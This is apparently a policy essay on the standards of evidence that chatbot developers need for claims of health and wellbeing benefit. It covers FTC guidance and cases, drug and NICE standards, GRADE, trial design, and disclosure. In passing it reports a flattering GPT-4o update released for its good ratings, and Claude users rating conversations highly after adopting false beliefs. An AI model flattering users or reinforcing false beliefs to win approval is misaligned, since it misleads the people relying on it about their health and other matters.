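The guides apply to a customer's letter or unprompted review only once the company features it in its marketing. If an ad presents the customer as a user of the product, the company may keep running it only while it has good reason to believe that the customer still uses the product. Experts and celebrities must also still hold the views they expressed, so the company has to check with them after a substantial change to the product. A pure opinion, such as a user saying that she enjoys talking to ChatGPT, needs no proof, but "ChatGPT cured my insomnia" needs proof because it is a claim about what the product does. It is less clear whether the FTC would treat an executive's answer in a podcast interview as advertising.

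### Stricter rules for health

The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) applies to apps as well as pills. The FTC generally expects anyone who advertises a health benefit to support the claim with randomised controlled trials. It accepts high-quality observational studies only where experts in the field accept them and trials aren't feasible, as with a supplement that might protect eyesight over decades. Customers' experiences are "never sufficient", even when a company collects them in a survey.

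Several of the FTC's examples apply closely to AI. In one, a supplement company accurately reports that more than 75% of its customers noticed better memory, and the FTC dismisses the survey as a collection of anecdotes. A survey asking chatbot users whether they feel healthier would have the same weakness. In another example, arthritis patients who drank a protein shake improved significantly over 90 days, but the control group improved about as much, so the company can't claim that the shake works. In a third, software raised people's scores on three laboratory tests of working memory, which doesn't support a claim that it improves memory in general. A chatbot's score on a medical exam is even weaker evidence that patients get better.

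When Anthropic studied emotional conversations with Claude, it found that users often expressed more positive feelings as a conversation went on. But Miles McCain, one of its researchers, told Axios in *How Claude became an emotional support bot* that the company couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, told Axios that showing durable benefits would take large, rigorous trials that run longer.

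The legal force of the health guidance is open to dispute. Lawyers at Kelley Drye object in *Misguided* that the FTC replaced a flexible standard with one that only randomised trials can meet. Harrison (2017) describes a case against Bayer in which a federal court rejected the government's demand for randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trials of the specific product, noting that "something less may do". When the FTC withdrew a separate policy on health apps in 2026, it wrote in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* that guidance generally creates no binding obligations. A company can therefore argue in court that evidence weaker than a randomised trial was enough, but it would struggle to make that argument for thank-you letters.

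In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress began to require companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works before they sell it. Under the FDA's rules, a study can compare the drug with a placebo, another dose, no treatment, another drug or, in special cases, the records of past patients. The FDA does not accept isolated case reports as evidence that a drug works.

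Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) bases the evidence it asks for on what a digital product does. Under its evidence standards framework, first published in 2018, NICE asks for relatively little evidence for software that helps a hospital run its appointments. If a product treats or diagnoses a condition, NICE wants a high-quality study that shows the claimed benefit compared with current care. The framework is for products the health service might buy, and is less relevant to apps people download themselves.

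Many guideline panels use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is on four levels, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, unpublished studies, or *indirectness*, meaning that the evidence concerns different people, products or outcomes from those being judged. They can raise an observational study's rating if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. Unsolicited letters would rate very low. The Therabot trial would start at high, but a reviewer would lower its rating as evidence about ChatGPT, which is a different product.

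| Standard | What it asks for | Does it reach a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC guides on testimonials | Evidence that the product works and that the featured result is typical | Yes, if the developer advertises with testimonials |
| FTC health guidance | Generally, randomised trials | Yes, if the developer advertises a health benefit |
| American drug law | Adequate and well-controlled investigations before sale | No |
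| NICE framework | More evidence for products that treat, diagnose or guide care | Only if the health service considers buying it |
| GRADE | A rating of certainty, with no minimum | Only if someone chooses to apply it |

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device, but this depends largely on whether the developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any. A developer can stay outside device law by disclaiming a medical purpose, even while its executives tell stories about medical rescues.

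### What the FTC has done about AI claims

The FTC's recent cases show that it will apply ordinary advertising law to AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In one, the FTC alleged that Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text "did no better than a coin toss". Workado had advertised that it trained the tool on a wide range of writing, but the FTC said the underlying model worked well only on academic text. The final order bars Workado from claiming that such a product is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. In another case, Air AI had told business owners that they were likely to earn substantial sums with its services. Its settlement with the FTC bans it from marketing business opportunities.

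Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* describes an earlier inquiry, in which FTC staff asked HeHealth for the evidence behind its claim that its app could detect sexually transmitted infections from images. The company withdrew the app and refunded customers.

None of these cases tested a claim that a general-purpose chatbot improves people's lives, which is much harder to check than a claim that a detector recognises AI-written text. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

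The FTC has begun to look at the large developers too. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information for a study of chatbots' effects on children. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Security incidents prompted the investigation, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials. If those contain claims of benefit, the FTC could ask what evidence the companies had for them at the time.

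### The argument for a stricter standard

Advertising law covers only part of what developers say about their products, and the FTC can pursue only a few cases a year. The argument for holding developers to a stricter standard in everything they say publicly, and in their own decisions, has four premises:

1. The evidence for a claim must match the kind of claim.
2. Testimonials support only existence claims.
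3. Developers profit from claims of benefit and control most of the data that could test them.
4. Claims of benefit influence how people deploy and use AI.

If these are true, a developer should not make a frequency, causal or net claim of benefit without matching evidence that outsiders can check.

Evidence should match the claim, which doesn't always require a randomised trial. A company can sample conversations to show how often its chatbot recommends emergency care. It needs a comparison only when it claims that the recommendations changed what happened to people.

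The premise about testimonials both overstates and understates what they can show. Some don't establish that a product helped even one person, since Alex P. had no way to know whether ChatGPT had saved his life. Others show more, because a single well-documented case can occasionally prove cause, and one letter from a pilot with 1,000 users is real evidence that a benefit is common. The argument depends only on the fact that letters from a billion users, who write at an unknown rate, can't show how often a product helps or whether it helps more than it harms.

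Developers profit from claims of benefit, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. That motive doesn't make any particular claim false, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results that reflect badly on their products. Developers' control over the data matters more, because outsiders often can't tell whether a favourable result is the only one a developer found. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) examined the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The technical documents contained little about how the companies protect individual users, and none of the websites named who was accountable for doing so. The study didn't cover Anthropic, which has given outside researchers some access to its usage data, so a developer's control over the data can be partial.

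The weakest premise is that claims of benefit influence deployment. Companies may release a model because a rival has released one, and people may use it because a friend does. Still, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update because its ratings were good, and when promoting GPT-5 it suggested that people ask AI about their own health. Such claims matter most when they lead someone to use a chatbot in place of something else. Someone who believes that a chatbot improves health may put off seeing a doctor, but there is very little risk in believing that it writes good limericks. The argument therefore supports strict standards for claims about health, safety and wellbeing, and much looser ones for most other claims.

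### When trials outlast the models they test

A developer could object that a trial takes a year to plan, run and publish, and that the model may have been retired by then, as GPT-4o was. If every new version needed its own trial, developers could never make an honest claim about a current product.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, interprets the Workado order as requiring the company to repeat its tests whenever it publicly claims that its software can detect AI, and to keep the software up to date with newer models. Repeating tests is practical for a detector, which a company can test on a few thousand documents in an afternoon, but not for a claim about users' health over a year.

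*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor abilities that many tasks depend on. If a model occasionally leaves facts out of discharge notes, visit summaries and patients' instructions, pooling the errors may reveal that it fails on long documents. A hospital can repeat such checks for every version of the model, but they don't measure whether patients benefit. Models in the Oxford trial identified conditions about 95% of the time on their own but were of little help to the people who consulted them.

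A better answer is to test access to the service, updates included. A company could offer a free subscription to half of a large random group of people who don't use its chatbot, and follow everyone for a year. Suppose 40% of those with the offer use the chatbot, compared with 10% of the others, and the group with the offer scores 0.03 points higher on a health scale. If the offer affects health only by getting people to use the chatbot, the average effect on those it brought in is

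$$\frac{0.03}{0.40 - 0.10} = 0.10 \text{ points}$$

This would show what a year of access did for people, whichever models they used, but not what the next year's models will do, so part of the objection stands. A developer can reasonably say "people with access to our chatbot in 2026 were healthier" and let readers judge how far that applies to later models.

### Effects too large to need a trial

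Doctors didn't need a randomised trial to learn that ether makes surgery painless. Glasziou and colleagues (2007) argue in *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* that some effects are so large compared with the normal course of a condition that bias can't plausibly explain them. One of their examples is the "mother's kiss", in which a parent blows into a child's mouth to dislodge something stuck in the nose. As a rough guide, they suggest that a treatment probably has a real effect if an outcome is at least ten times as common with it as without it.

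Some benefits of AI meet this test. The Ukrainian who cannot speak now talks with friends through a program he built with Claude. Showing that the program helped him doesn't require a control group, because his inability to speak was stable, the change was immediate, and nothing else could explain it. A developer should be free to claim benefits of this kind without a trial.

Most claims about health and wellbeing are different because people often improve anyway. If half of anxious people feel better within a few months without help, even a perfect chatbot could only double the share who improve. A tenfold ratio of praise to complaints in a company's inbox doesn't satisfy the rule that Glasziou and colleagues propose, because the rule assumes that someone has counted the patients who didn't get better. In the worked example at the start, praise outnumbered complaints ten to one although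 the product had helped and harmed equal numbers of people.

### The people whom delay harms

Holding back a better model can also harm people, and they are even less visible than the people a chatbot harms. OpenAI estimates that about 200 million people ask ChatGPT about health care each week. If a new version would save the life of one in 100,000 of them over a year, delaying it for that year would mean 2,000 more deaths. The relatives would never learn that a better model had existed, so they would not know to complain or sue. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, since the public can see the people a bad drug harmed but not those who died waiting for a good one.

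This is a strong objection to requiring a trial before every release. It is much weaker against a standard for claims, because a company can release a model and say truthfully that it doesn't yet know the effect on health. If the company claims no benefit, some people who would have benefited won't try the model. But an unfounded claim could draw in people who would have been better off with a doctor. Without evidence, nobody can tell whether the new version prevents or causes one death in 100,000. If it causes one, a year's delay would save 2,000 lives.

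When a company can't offer a new feature to everyone at once, it can run a trial without delaying the release by choosing at random who gets it first and comparing them with those who wait. Where people have no good alternative, it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for release, as the FDA does when it grants accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses.

### Continued use as evidence of value

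Why should a company need a randomised trial to say that its chatbot is good for people who keep using it? More than a billion people use chatbots, mostly by choice, and can stop whenever they like. They know more about their own lives than any researcher does. Economists routinely infer from such choices that people value a product, and no one expects a café to run a trial before claiming that its customers enjoy coffee.

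In many cases, continued use of a model is good evidence that it helps the user. A programmer can see whether the code runs, and will soon stop asking a model whose code doesn't. METR's early experiment shows, though, that she might misjudge how much time the model saves. Users who quit are evidence too, so a company that cites continued use should publish how many people quit as well as how many stay.

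Continued use is much weaker evidence of benefit when users can't check what they got. In its health guidance, the FTC similarly asks for better evidence when consumers would struggle to judge a claim for themselves. Users who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude gave those conversations more thumbs-up than average. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. In both cases, people would keep using a product that may be bad for them. Continued use can support a claim that people find a chatbot worth using, but not that it makes them healthier or happier.

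### Asserting a harm and guarding against it

Critics of AI companies should meet the same standard when they make the same kinds of claim. "Chatbots cause suicide" is a causal claim, and "ChatGPT is making people lonelier" is a causal claim that also implies the effect is common. Lawsuits and news stories can't show that either is generally true, for the same reasons that thank-you letters can't show that chatbots prevent suicide or reduce loneliness. Critics may also have something to gain, such as damages, donations or readers.

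Taking a precaution requires less evidence than asserting a harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected harm is real, $L$ the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the precaution, including any benefit it removes. The precaution is worth taking when

$$pL > C$$

A 10% chance is far too low to justify saying that a chatbot kills people. But if the chatbot would cause 100 deaths a year in that case, the expected toll is ten, and a change to its replies that prevented those deaths with little downside would clearly be worthwhile. Ending every conversation about suicide might prevent the same ten deaths. But if there is also a 50% chance that these conversations save 30 people a year, ending them would lose 15 expected lives to save ten. Before taking a precaution that could remove large benefits, a developer therefore needs good evidence about those benefits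 as well as the harms.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state's legislature, reasoned this way in *AI Chatbots* (2026). JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm across the population, but still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm and voluntary commitments by social media companies had largely failed. By the end of July, 16 states had passed laws on chatbots.

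The evidence JCOTS describes justifies some of its proposals better than others. Making companies disclose more would do little harm and would improve the evidence. Restricting how chatbots talk to distressed people could do much more harm if those conversations help. JCOTS recognises that untested policies carry risks and recommends that legislators review the effects of any law they pass.

GRADE separates belief from action in the same way. A guideline panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient's life is in danger, as long as it states how uncertain the evidence is.

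Developers can also use precautionary reasoning. If a new feature would probably help people and is unlikely to hurt them, a company can justify releasing it on weak evidence, just as a legislator can justify a safeguard with few drawbacks. But neither can then cite the decision as proof that the benefit or harm was real.

### One claim rewritten four ways

Suppose a developer wants to announce that "our chatbot improves people's health". This could mean at least four things:

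| Kind of claim | Rewritten | Study needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A user went to hospital after our chatbot warned her, and doctors found dangerously high blood pressure. | The full conversation, checked against her medical record |
| Frequency | Our chatbot urges 90% of users who report sudden loss of vision to get immediate care, and 60% of them do. | A random sample of all such conversations, with follow-up of the users |
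| Causal | Adults with access to our chatbot for a year spent fewer days ill than similar adults without it. | A randomised trial that counts everyone assigned, including those who quit |
| Net | Our chatbot adds more healthy life than it takes away, across all its users. | A very large randomised trial, a way to find rare harms, and stated weights for different outcomes |

The existence claim is the easiest to support but the least informative. It can be true even if the warning didn't save the user, since she might have gone to hospital anyway. The frequency claim would help someone decide whether to trust the chatbot in an emergency, but to support it the developer has to find out what users did after they closed the app. The causal claim depends on what the comparison group used instead of the chatbot, so the developer should include that in the announcement.

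The net claim is far harder than the other three. Health economists often measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a chatbot gives each of a million users an extra 0.001 QALYs, about nine hours of full health, but its bad advice kills 20 people who would each have had 30 more healthy years. The total is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 - 20 \times 30 = 400 \text{ QALYs}$$

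With 40 deaths instead of 20, the total would be −200. In a trial that gave the chatbot to 10,000 people, the expected number of such deaths would be below one in either case, so the trial couldn't show whether the product helps or harms on balance. It would also probably miss the benefit. If the standard deviation of QALYs between people is 0.2 over the year, researchers would need more than 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.001.

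Few organisations could run a trial that size, but a company with a billion users might be able to. Until one does, a developer can publish narrower claims it can support, such as "200 million people a week ask our chatbot about health, and we have not yet measured whether this makes them healthier".

### Disclosure, preregistration and outside access

Developers could start by disclosing more about the user stories they already publish. For each story, a company could say how it found the user, how many similar stories and complaints it had received, which model the user had, and what usually happens to people who try the same thing. If it doesn't know what usually happens, it would have to say so. The FTC already expects advertisers to disclose typical results and any family or business ties that the audience wouldn't expect.

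*Preregistration* means publishing the plan of a study, including its main outcomes, before the study begins. The FTC's health guidance shows why this matters. In one example, a company tests a brain stimulation device on eight measures of depression and finds an improvement on one. If the device did nothing and the measures were independent, a company that counted any result with a 5% chance of arising by luck would still have a 34% chance of at least one success:

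$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$$

In another, a juice company advertises a favourable trial of 50 people and ignores its better trial of 100 people, which found no benefit. Outsiders can spot this only if they know the larger trial took place.

Companies may hesitate to register a study whose result could embarrass them. Regulators or journals could give them a reason to register by rejecting any claim of benefit that rests on an unregistered trial. A company could still drop a registered study, but the register would show that it had planned one.

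JCOTS wants the law to require more transparency, because commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety tests. Incident-reporting laws cover little of the harm that ordinary users suffer and none of the benefit. Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders some access to usage data, but no way to follow people who stopped using the product.

A company could include people who quit in its evidence by asking a random sample of new users, when they sign up, for permission to contact them a year later. Independent researchers could then run the follow-up and publish the results without needing the company's approval. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, as METR found when studying programmers, so the researchers would also need to compare the two groups' usage records.

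Some people who agree to a follow-up still won't answer it. Suppose 10,000 people give permission, 7,000 answer a year later, and 60% of those say their health has improved. The true share for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the missing 3,000 improved, to 72%, if all of them did. The researchers should publish that range alongside the 60% and spend any remaining money on finding the missing people.
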